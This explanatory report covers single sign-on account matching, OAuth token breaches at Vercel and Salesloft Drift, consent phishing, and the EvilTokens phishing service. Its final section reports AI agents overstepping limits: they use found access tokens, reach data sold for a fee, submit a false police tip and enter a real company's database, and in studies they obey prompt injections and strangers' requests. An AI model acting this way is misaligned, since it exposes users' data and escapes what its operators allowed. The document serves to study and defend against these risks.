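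In the last step of a login, the service matches the provider's statement to a local account. This step can go wrong even when nobody has stolen anything. An ID token usually contains an email address and a subject identifier, which is a number or string that the provider assigns to one user and never reuses. The OpenID Foundation's standard, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, says that services may rely only on the subject identifier, together with the name of the provider that issued it, to identify a user. It forbids them to use an email address as the unique identifier, because a provider may later give the same address to someone else.

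Liu, Gao and Wang (2021), in *An Investigation of Identity-Account Inconsistency in Single Sign-On*, tested whether services follow this rule. They set up Google business email on their own domain, opened accounts on 100 popular websites, and then changed the address or the identifier between logins.

| Situation | Email address | Subject identifier | Sites that allowed the login |
|---|---|---|---|
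| The user changed address at the provider | Different | Same | 70 |
| The user opened the account without single sign-on | Same | None on file | 79 |
| The provider deleted the identity, and a new one received its address | Same | Different | 52 |

The 70 sites in the first row were right to allow the login, since the identifier showed that the user was the same person. The other 30 refused to log in the account's rightful owner. Liu and colleagues count a site as vulnerable if it allowed the login in either of the other two situations, and 80 of the 100 did.

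The 52 sites in the last row are the clearest failures. Each had an identifier on file, received a different one and opened the account anyway. At 41 sites, the old and the new identity could both log in to the same account. The 79 sites in the middle row are harder to judge. They had no identifier to compare, and most people who arrive with a matching address are probably owners who opened the account with a password and now want to use Google. A site could still ask for that password once before linking the account to Google.

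When Liu and colleagues checked, Gmail never reissued a deleted personal email address, but Hotmail and Yahoo did. Companies that paid for email on their own domain could reassign a deleted address immediately, and because they paid for each user, they had a reason to delete old accounts. Of 50 US universities, 32 let students change their addresses, which could make their old ones available to other people.

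Liu and colleagues advise identity providers not to reuse addresses, and they advise services to update the address on file whenever the identifier matches. They suggest that people open long-term accounts only with an address they expect to keep, and delete the accounts connected to an address before losing it. They reported their findings to the affected sites, some of which began working on fixes.

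Intruders have exploited email matching. Krebs on Security's *Crooks Bypassed Google's Email Verification to Create Workspace Accounts, Access 3rd-Party Services* (2024) reported that people had created accounts in Google Workspace, Google's business service, for addresses they did not control. They used these accounts to sign in to other services, apparently including one reader's Dropbox account. The fault was in Google's verification, which Google then fixed, and the reader's address had not changed owners.

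### Domains of companies that have closed

When a company closes and lets its domain expire, whoever buys the domain can recreate all the company's old email addresses. Dylan Ayrey of the security firm Truffle Security bought one such domain and set up Google Workspace on it. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey reports that he could then use Google sign-in to enter former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and several personnel systems, some of which held tax documents and social security numbers. He could not access the old emails, and SC Media's *Millions of online accounts tied to failed startups can be taken over* noted that no other data held by Google was exposed.

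Ayrey's test shows that the problem is real, but the headline figure of 10 million accounts is a rough estimate. Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale and assumed that each company had ten employees who each used ten services. Ayrey also says only about half of startups use Google Workspace, which would reduce the figure to 5 million. Even that estimate holds only if nobody had deleted the accounts and every service matched users by address or domain.

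Ayrey submitted the report on 30 September 2024, and Google closed it two days later, declining to treat it as a flaw in its login system. Google reopened the case in December, after a security conference had accepted Ayrey's talk on the subject, and paid a reward of $1,337. In a statement to SC Media, Google attributed the risk to customers that shut down and forget to delete their accounts at other services. It advised companies to close their domains properly and services to use the subject identifier, and later gave more prominence in its documentation to the warning against identifying users by email address.

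Ayrey replied that services cannot rely on the identifier, because it sometimes changes for the same user. An engineer at a large technology company had told Ayrey that this happened in about 0.04% of Google logins, or hundreds of users a week. (SC Media gives the figure as 0.4%.) Google said it had seen no evidence that the identifier changes.

Even if the engineer is right, identifiers change so rarely that a service could ask for more proof whenever one does. According to SC Media, Ayrey said in the conference talk that no service adds such a step to Google logins, because product managers object to anything that slows users down. The problem is therefore partly the services' choice, and Ayrey's claim that they cannot protect themselves seems too strong.

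Ayrey has a better argument about services that let anyone with an address at a company's domain join its shared workspace. Every newcomer to such a workspace has a new identifier, so checking it would not reveal that the domain had changed owners. Ayrey therefore proposed that Google add a permanent identifier for each customer's workspace as well as one for each user. Neither identifier would stop the domain's new owner from receiving password resets at the old addresses.

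### When single sign-on is worth the risk

Single sign-on reduces the number of passwords that someone can steal or guess. If a user had opened accounts through Facebook on all 95 services studied by Ghasemisharif and colleagues, only two would have required a password. A thief who learned a password the user had reused everywhere could not have entered the other 93 directly. The researchers present this as evidence of how much a hijacked Facebook account extends an intruder's reach, but it is also a good reason to have fewer passwords.

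The remaining login can be much better protected than most sites' own logins, since few of the sites that Li and colleagues tested offered a second factor or stopped an unfamiliar login. A small shop that accepts Google logins gets Google's protections without building its own, and Google can tell the shop whether the user completed multi-factor authentication.

For employers, the main advantage of single sign-on is often that disabling one account prevents a former employee from starting new sessions at any connected service, but this doesn't always work. *TS-2023-009* (2023), a security notice from the private-network software company Tailscale, warned that people could create personal Google accounts under variations of their work address. The employer did not control these accounts, so former employees could still use them to open services after the original was disabled.

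For an organisation, these benefits will usually outweigh the risk of relying on one account if it requires a strong second factor, turns off separate passwords, and chooses services that match users by identifier and let administrators end sessions. Otherwise, it has added an account that opens everything, and most of the old ways in still work. Ayrey criticises Google's system but still recommends that startups enforce single sign-on with two-factor authentication.

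For individuals, much of the risk already lies in the mailbox, because most sites will reset a password for anyone who can read the account holder's email. Using the email provider as the identity provider therefore adds less risk than it seems to, while using a different company creates a second account that can open the same services.

What an AI agent can reach through single sign-on depends on the kind of access it has. If Ana's photo site accepts only her Google login, an assistant with a read-only mail token cannot get in, because there is no password to reset by email. An agent that works in a browser where she is logged in to Google can enter the photo site and nearly everything else she has connected to that account.

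## OAuth grants, long-lived tokens and stored secrets

An assistant that sorts mail overnight has to work while its user is away. It usually does this through an OAuth grant, and the company that runs it stores the resulting tokens on its own servers. Anyone who breaks into those servers may be able to use the tokens too.

### From the consent screen to the application's servers

Suppose Ana connects a new assistant to her Google account. Google shows her a consent screen once, with the application's name and the scopes it requests. If she approves, Google issues the application an access token and a refresh token, which Ana never sees. The application stores both on its servers so that it can use Google's services later, as Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (2026).

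The scope limits what the tokens can do at Google, but not what the company does with messages it has already copied or how well it guards the tokens. A stolen access token usually works for whoever holds it.

An access token often expires within about an hour, so a thief who has only that token soon loses access. If the thief also has the refresh token, they might be able to keep getting new access tokens until Google stops accepting it. Hardt's standard requires an application that has its own credentials to present them with the refresh token. This helps if only the refresh token leaks, but someone who has broken into the application's servers may find both the token and the credentials.

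The company doesn't have to store Ana's password, but it still stores a credential, and so does every other company whose application she has approved. A break-in at any of them can expose the tokens of all its users, including users who chose strong passwords and never clicked on anything suspicious.

### Why a new password may not end the access

An application uses a token instead of the password, so the token can keep working after the password changes. Providers can cancel tokens when that happens, but users can't rely on it. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) warns that tokens for third-party applications survive password changes and that organisations rarely review them after the first approval. A second factor doesn't help either, because the provider asks for it at login and a program with a valid token doesn't need to log in.

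The usual remedy is to withdraw the application's access in the account's security settings, but cancelling tokens may not take effect immediately. While investigating a phishing campaign in 2026, Microsoft found that ending a user's sessions often cancelled only the refresh tokens. Existing access tokens stayed valid for up to an hour, and the intruders frequently used that time. Microsoft therefore recommends disabling the account temporarily, even though this interrupts the owner's work.

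### Credentials inside readable data

A scope limits what a token can do at one service, but the data there may include credentials for others. Customers paste keys into support tickets when reporting a fault, and developers keep database passwords in a project's settings. A program that can only read tickets can still copy a key from one and use it at another service with whatever permissions the key carries, which may include changing or deleting things.

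Suppose Ben also runs a small website. He sends his hosting company a support ticket that contains an API key, a string that a program presents in place of a password. Anyone who has the key can change the site. The hosting company later connects an AI tool to its support system with a read-only token. Ben never approved the tool and may not know it exists, but anyone who controls its token could find his key and alter his website. In Miller's terms, the tool has permission to read tickets and authority over the site.

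Stored keys are harder to contain than password reset codes in a mailbox, though both are credentials inside readable data. A reset code soon expires, and using it changes the password, so the owner is likely to notice at the next login. A key can sit in an old ticket for years and still work, and someone else can use it without affecting the owner's access. Even if the hosting company revoked the tool's token, a copy of Ben's key would keep working until he replaced it.

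### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other businesses. In April 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had reached its internal systems through an AI product that one of its employees used.

The product came from Context.ai, a small company that had released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's AI agents helped people work on presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also take actions in a user's other applications. In a statement of 19 April, Context.ai said that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and "granted 'Allow All' permissions". It added that Vercel's own settings appeared to have let the employee grant such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

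The bulletin from Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's statement together give this sequence:

1. The intruder broke into Context.ai's cloud servers and probably took the tokens of some people who used the office suite. Context.ai says it detected and stopped the break-in in March 2026.
2. The intruder apparently used one of these tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
3. That account gave the intruder access to the employee's Vercel account.
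4. From there, the intruder entered a Vercel environment and moved through internal systems.
5. The intruder listed customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs, and decrypted those that customers had not marked as sensitive.

The third step, from the Workspace account into Vercel's systems, remains publicly unexplained. Vercel says only that control of the Workspace account "enabled" the intruder to enter the employee's Vercel account, and Trend Micro notes that nobody has disclosed the technique. Vercel and Context.ai also describe the second step differently. Vercel says the intruder took over the Workspace account, while Context.ai says the intruder used a token to access it, which could mean much less than full control. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether a narrower grant would have stopped the intruder from reaching the Vercel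 account.

The intruder's route into Context.ai is also uncertain. The security firm Hudson Rock found that malware called Lumma Stealer had stolen a Context.ai employee's work credentials in February. The Hacker News (2026) reported this as a possible origin of the breach. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its evidence, but that statement does not mention malware.

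When Context.ai discovered the break-in, it hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the servers. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, from Vercel and from its own further investigation. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it. The provider has to revoke them, and it will do so only if somebody knows they were stolen.

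Environment variables often hold secrets such as database passwords or payment service keys. Vercel's customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value afterwards. Other variables could be decrypted to plain text. According to Trend Micro, the protection was off by default, and developers had to turn it on for each variable. Vercel said in April that it had no evidence that the intruder had seen any variables marked as sensitive. Trend Micro also relays a statement by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, that the intruder gained further access by going through the unprotected variables. Readable secrets may therefore have helped the intruder within Vercel as well as exposing its customers.

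Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. It first identified what it called a limited subset, then found a small number of additional accounts in a wider search of its logs. In that search, it also found a few accounts with signs of intrusions that apparently were unrelated to this incident and did not start at Vercel. The company also checked with GitHub, Microsoft and others that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes for other developers.

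Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so an organisation with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 credentials there. That range is better read as an upper limit, because some variables hold ordinary settings rather than secrets. It describes how much such a breach could expose at a large organisation, not what this intruder took. Trend Micro also corrected the first version of its analysis, which had overstated the breach. The intruder could read unprotected variables only for teams whose access they had obtained.

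At least one key may have leaked before Vercel warned anyone. A customer reported that OpenAI had sent a warning about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, and said the key had only ever been stored in Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single report and does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then. A seller using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million, but a Google analyst quoted by The Hacker News thought the seller was probably an impostor.

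Vercel told customers to replace each exposed key before deleting a project or their account, because the keys would still give access to databases and other services elsewhere after the deletion. In April, Vercel said it would make new variables sensitive by default, according to The Hacker News. It declared the incident closed on 16 October.

Vercel's bulletin traces the breach to Context.ai, while Context.ai points to the employee's approval and Vercel's settings. These explanations are compatible, since a narrower grant would have made the stolen token less useful, and better protection at Context.ai might have kept the broad grant from harming Vercel. The customers whose keys the intruder read had no say in the grant or in Context.ai's security, and most had probably never heard of Context.ai.

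### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases, so Drift held tokens that gave it access to that data.

The intrusion began several months before the thefts, according to Salesloft, which relied on an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant. The intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the intruder later entered Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

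*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes what the intruder did with the tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service, and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Larsen and colleagues judged that the campaign's main purpose was to collect credentials. Salesforce accepted the tokens as valid, so the intruder didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

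On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later, Google warned that the theft had gone beyond Salesforce and that customers should treat every token connected to Drift as exposed. On 9 August, the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens worked only for the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not for other accounts at the same company.

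Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, only 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Those 22 may not include every affected company, since some may not have finished investigating or may prefer not to announce the result. Several of the companies that confirmed they were affected sell security products. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* names Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium.

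Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and network services for websites, published one of the most detailed accounts. The intruder first accessed Cloudflare's Salesforce data on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August, they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The copy included subject lines, correspondence and contact details, but no attachments.

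Cloudflare does not ask customers to put keys or passwords in support cases, but some had done so while describing a problem. The company searched the copied text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity involving those tokens. The text may have contained more credentials, because Cloudflare searched for its own secrets and customers could also have pasted keys for other companies' services. Cloudflare told customers to treat any credentials they had shared in support cases as exposed.

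Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens before Cloudflare had heard about the breach. Cloudflare received a warning on 23 August and formally notified its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the intruder had copied the data. Revoking the tokens prevented more copying from Salesforce, but it did not protect a customer whose key was already in the copied text.

The intruder clearly wanted to use one company's data to enter other systems, but there is little evidence that they succeeded. On 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce data, the intruder tried a Cloudflare customer's API token. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare could not tell where it came from. Neither Google nor Cloudflare describes a case in which a key from the stolen data let the intruder into another company. Cloudflare still suspects that the intruder will use the information to launch further attacks on customers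 of the affected organisations.

### When the user approves the intruder's access

Instead of stealing a token, an intruder can persuade someone to grant one. In consent phishing, the intruder registers an application with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, gives it a harmless-looking name, and sends the victim a link to its approval request. The login page and consent screen are real, so checking the web address doesn't reveal the trick.

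The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a public warning dated 1 September, describes a campaign that began in late 2025. The intruders sent messages to the personal accounts of prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. In some messages they posed as government officials or journalists and offered a file to read. In earlier ones they pretended to be organising an event and asked targets to verify their identity. If a target approved the application's request for access, the intruder could use it to read and send email and open files.

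The FBI says that changing a password does not end the access, though victims may think it does, and that they must remove the application in their security settings. The FBI's warning shows that attackers are using this method against prominent people, but it gives no number of victims, so it does not show how common the method is.

Microsoft has published figures for a related operation called EvilTokens, which *Unmasking EvilTokens* (Microsoft, 2026) describes as one of the leading services that sell ready-made phishing tools to other criminals. Its customers mostly used a different kind of approval, meant for televisions, printers and other devices that are awkward to type on. Such a device normally shows a short code, which its owner enters in a browser on a phone or computer to log the device in. In these attacks, the intruder started the login and sent the victim the code under some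 pretext. A victim who entered it on Microsoft's real page logged the intruder in.

A second factor offers little protection here. It would have protected most of the Instagram accounts discussed earlier, because the intruders could not supply it. The victims of EvilTokens supplied it themselves when they unknowingly logged in for the intruder. Those who were already logged in only had to enter the device code and confirm.

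*Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that EvilTokens launched in February 2026 and cost $1,500 to join, then $500 a month. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 email inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, an average of little more than one inbox each (Greig, 2026). Most of the organisations were in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and France. Microsoft has not said how many of these break-ins led to money being stolen.

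The service also included AI tools that could summarise and translate a victim's mail, find discussions of payments, work out who held which role, and suggest whom to impersonate. Microsoft said that criminals used to need days or weeks to search an inbox for opportunities for fraud, and that EvilTokens largely automated the search so that it took minutes.

Here the useful information in the mail was often about people rather than keys. An intruder who learns who approves invoices and which suppliers that person trusts may need only a convincing message to get that person to send money. The mailbox's scopes don't include the company's bank account, and the intruder has no permission to make a payment. But the intruder gains authority over a payment through an employee who has that permission, much as Bob writes to a file through Alice in Miller's example.

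In September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites that ran the service and disabled 150 more domains. British police arrested two men whom Microsoft described as alleged operators, and both were on bail while the investigation continued. Other groups offer similar services. In May, the FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) had warned about Kali365, which first appeared in April and also spread mainly through Telegram.

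### How the cases compare

| Case | What the user had done | How the intruder got access | What could outlast the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Approved a real product with very broad permissions | Probably took tokens from Context.ai's servers | Keys in customers' environment variables |
| Salesloft Drift | Connected a real product to company data | Took tokens from Drift's servers | Keys in copied support cases |
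| Consent phishing | Approved the intruder's application | Received a token directly | Copies of mail and files |
| EvilTokens | Entered the intruder's code on a real login page | Received a token directly | Mail rules that the intruder had created |

The intruders did not need the account owner's password in any of these cases, and the services that accepted the tokens had no obvious reason to refuse them. Microsoft's investigation of the phishing campaign associated with EvilTokens found that some intruders set up the mail rules listed in the last row, which hid or redirected the owner's messages. These rules could keep working without the owner noticing, even after the owner had ended the intruder's access.

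Users can defeat consent phishing by refusing unexpected approval requests, and they can defeat the method EvilTokens used by never entering a code that a stranger has sent. Such care would not have protected the companies that had connected Drift, because Drift was a genuine product and the theft took place on its maker's servers. Those companies could only have decided not to connect it, given it less access, or kept secrets out of the data it could read.

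In comments quoted by The Hacker News, Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security describes the Vercel and Drift breaches as following the same pattern, in which attackers break into a small software vendor, steal the tokens it holds for its customers, and use them to enter hundreds of other companies. This fits Drift better than Vercel. The Drift intruder used many tokens in parallel to take similar data from many companies. At Vercel, the known damage came from one employee's Google account, and the intruder went through several more systems before reaching customers' keys. An organisation could therefore judge the Drift risk fairly well by looking at what Drift's token could read, but the same check on the Vercel employee's token would not have been enough.

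Blasco also says that none of this required a new kind of AI attack, and the published accounts support that. Context.ai and Drift both sold AI products, but nobody has reported that either breach involved a misbehaving or manipulated AI model. The intruders took tokens from ordinary cloud servers, and a calendar application with the same grants would have exposed the same data. Blasco still thinks AI agents make the problem worse, because young companies without mature security programmes now hold many grants with very broad scopes. Context.ai's agents, for example, could act in a user's other applications only if the user gave them access.

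The evidence that AI helped the intruders is much stronger for EvilTokens than for the attack on Vercel. Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the Vercel attack, but he inferred this from the intruder's speed and knowledge of the company, and Trend Micro treats his claim as an interpretation. EvilTokens included AI tools for searching a victim's mail in the service it sold.

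## How AI agents come to use access nobody meant to give

The intruders who broke into Drift and Context.ai stole tokens and used them without involving an AI model. An outsider who can get an agent to use its access for them doesn't need to steal a token.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, on a machine shared by many paying customers. The operators had let the compiler write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and they kept the customers' billing records in the same directory. Customers could choose the file where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

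The compiler was a deputy for both the operators and the customer, with permissions from each. Hardy called it confused because it couldn't keep track of which permission it was using for whom. The operating system checked only that the program had permission to write to the file. The compiler accidentally gave the customer authority similar to what Miller's Alice gives by design when she writes to a file for someone who can't.

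An email agent is in much the same position. It holds a token from its user and reads text that anyone can send. When the agent forwards a message, the mail service can check that the token is valid, but not whether the user or a stranger's email prompted the action. The agent also has a harder job than the compiler, which received the file name separately from everything else. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the mailbox as one body of text and has to work out which parts to act on.

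An agent can go beyond what its user intended when it follows instructions hidden in something it reads, or acts on a plausible request from someone without authority. It can also do so without any outsider involved, by finding a way around an obstacle it meets during a task. Hardy's term "confused deputy" doesn't fit this last case, because nobody has misled the agent.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

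In August 2025, Brave, which makes a web browser, published a demonstration of prompt injection against Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant could act in the user's logged-in sessions, including webmail. When Brave's researchers asked it to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions, it followed them and disclosed the email address of the user's Perplexity account and a one-time login code sent to that address. Anyone with both could take over the account.

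Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A later one seemed to work when Brave retested it on 13 August, but after publishing its findings a week later, Brave found that the flaw was still not fully fixed and reported it again. Brave has a commercial interest in showing that a competitor's browser is unsafe, though Perplexity's repeated attempts at a fix suggest that the flaw was real. The demonstration involved no actual victims, but it showed an agent using an emailed code to get from one account into another, which is the route *Agentic Email* warns about.

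In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested email agents on a much larger scale. The 2026 version covers agents built with four software frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3.5. The attacker could send mail to the victim's address but had no other access. The attacker's messages misrepresented the condition of the mailbox so that a harmful action looked like routine maintenance.

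The researchers studied five mailbox operations: showing the user a message, searching, creating a draft, sending it, and deleting mail. They combined these into four attacker goals and ran 120 trials of each.

| Attacker's goal | Operations needed | Successful trials (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the victim's private mail | Search, draft, send | 92 (76.7%) |
| Send phishing messages to the victim's contacts | Search, draft, send | 81 (67.5%) |
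| Show the victim false information | Show content | 95 (79.2%) |
| Clutter the mailbox or remove messages | Draft or delete | 85 (70.8%) |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 353 of the 480 trials (73.5%). The rate ranged from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. More familiar kinds of prompt injection, which tell the agent to do something else, succeeded in only 4.6% to 8.1% of trials. The best automated method tested for comparison reached 33.1%. Models have evidently become fairly good at ignoring crude instructions, but that is little evidence of how they handle a message written to fit the agent's normal work.

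In 48 of the 127 failures, the model doubted or ignored the false claim or did not accept the supposed remedy, and in another 16 it refused outright. By this count, the model itself rejected the attack in 64 of the 480 trials. In 12 other failures, the agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation. Many of the rest were accidents, such as the agent completing only part of the task or using the wrong tool. Seven attacks failed because the agent lacked the tool or permission it needed.

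Wu and colleagues then tried the method on 63 email applications that people can install, again with their own accounts and invented mail. They tested each application with all six models on Gmail, and with GPT-5.2 on as many of ten email services as it supported. They report that all 870 combinations eventually leaked a private message, after fewer than two attempts on average. The total appears to count the 63 combinations of GPT-5.2 and Gmail twice, since they belong to both sets of tests. The 100% figure isn't comparable to the 73.5%, because the researchers kept trying until they succeeded. A real attacker could do the same, since sending another email takes almost no effort.

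Of the 63 applications, 57 carried out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each one. The other six required confirmation for sensitive actions, which should have limited what a hijacked agent could do, but the paper counts those six as hijacked too. The researchers notified 67 vendors, of which 22 had acknowledged the risk by publication, and the flaws remained unfixed.

The study shows that an outsider could often get a chosen message out of a mailbox. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could use an email agent to reset a password, because none of the four goals was to enter another account. A model might be less likely to release a login code than the billing statements used in the trials, and a code soon expires. But the applications had no separate barrier around messages containing login codes, and their tokens gave access to both kinds of message.

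The study also shows how much depends on the agent's permissions. Ana's assistant has a read-only token, so the only one of the four goals that would be possible within the mailbox is showing her false information. But the assistant can also open web pages, which gives it another way to send information out.

### Plausible requests from people without authority

Someone who can talk to an agent directly may not need to hide anything. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and could run commands, change files and talk to people on Discord, a chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks,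 and many tried to make something go wrong.

Each agent had an owner, but the agents often did what other people asked. In one case, a researcher accused Ash, a Kimi agent owned by someone else, of a breach of privacy, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of messages, Ash supplied nine more unrelated emails in full.

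Another Kimi agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, in which the researchers had planted a social security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number. But it then gave a list of recent emails to a stranger who cited a made-up project deadline and, when asked, provided the emails' full contents, including the social security number. When asked to check that nothing was missing, it listed all 18 conversations from the past 12 hours.

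Jarvis's refusal shows that the model could recognise the number as sensitive when someone named it, but it did not apply the same caution to a message that contained the number. This matters for account recovery because reset codes also arrive in ordinary emails, and someone can ask for everything that arrived today without mentioning codes. The researchers did not test this with reset codes, and neither case involved an attempt to enter another account.

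The agents using Claude Opus 4.6 also carried out most requests from people who did not own them, including listing, storing and transferring files. They refused some, such as one for their configuration files. When a researcher asked one agent, Doug, to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and declined, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

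Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate how often they occur. One example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. They also describe several attacks that the agents resisted. The agents ran on early software that often broke down, had very broad access, and served owners who wanted to see them fail. A commercial assistant would probably have tighter controls, although Meta's recovery tool lacked a basic control.

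A more controlled experiment separates the effect of a false claim from an agent's general readiness to help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that an agreement or company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, the sender made a request without claiming such authority, sometimes adding that a reply from the assistant would be fine. The assistant could send email, but in the restrictive version of the test its user had asked only for a summary, so it should never have replied.

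LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. The false claim made only a small difference, and the main problem was that the model treated a request to summarise as permission to reply. A version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that this training taught the model to ignore text that looks like an attack without teaching it to consider what the user had authorised. The unwanted replies were mostly harmless acknowledgements, so the rates would probably be lower for actions with more obvious consequences.

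### When the agent finds its own way

Agents can also exceed their instructions when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes four groups of cases on real websites: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, but Anthropic did not name the organisations.

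The clearest case of found credentials involved Claude Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model read the settings file of a local government's property map, found working access tokens in it, and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. The Drift intruder had also searched readable data for credentials, but nobody had told Claude to look for a way in. Anthropic gave fewer details than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses, so it is hard to judge whether the tokens gave access to anything that the public map did not already show.

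In another case, the same model was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried data for which the agency normally charged a fee. This apparently led to a dispute with officials in Georgia later in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that an old version of the agency's website issued these tokens to visitors. The data consisted of total vote counts, and Anthropic said the model had not accessed the voter registration system or individual records. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that the secretary of state's office disputed the claim that Claude had bypassed a paywall, saying the information was on its free public data site.

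Either way, the website gave a token to anyone who asked, so the model did not steal this one. In Miller's terms, every visitor already had authority to see the figures, whatever the agency intended. The case is still evidence about how the model behaves, because it requested the token on its own initiative to get data that it believed, or had reason to believe, was for sale.

The false police tip shows how an agent can follow the wording of its instructions and still do something its operator would have forbidden. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On 18 July, the model submitted an invented witness report on a page about an unsolved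 murder, which the police marked as spam. Anthropic judged that the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, where the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. It says these cases had minimal real-world impact and, as far as it knows, involved no customer data. None of the four groups concerns account recovery or single sign-on. The property map is evidence that a model may use credentials it happens to find, but not that it would open a reset link to finish a task. If Ana asked her assistant to find out why a parcel was late and the shop's login page stood in the way, resetting her password would be a similar workaround. It is not known whether a current model would do this.

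Anthropic had earlier disclosed more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, according to Fortune (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database belonging to a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It continued even after seeing apparent evidence that the system was real.

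These incidents also involved credentials, but they are weaker evidence about everyday assistants because the models' task was to break into something and the testers had removed the safeguards that normally limit hacking. The models were mainly wrong about where they were and whom they were attacking. The October cases caused less harm but are closer to what an email assistant might do, because the models had ordinary jobs such as gathering statistics.

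### From demonstrations to real risk

Most of this evidence comes from people who were looking for failures. Wu and colleagues controlled both the attacker's account and the victim's. *Agents of Chaos* planted the secrets it later extracted, and Brave attacked a competitor's product. People directed the large incidents of 2025 and 2026, including the Drift, Vercel and EvilTokens break-ins. The Instagram case is partly an exception, because the intruders worked through an AI assistant.

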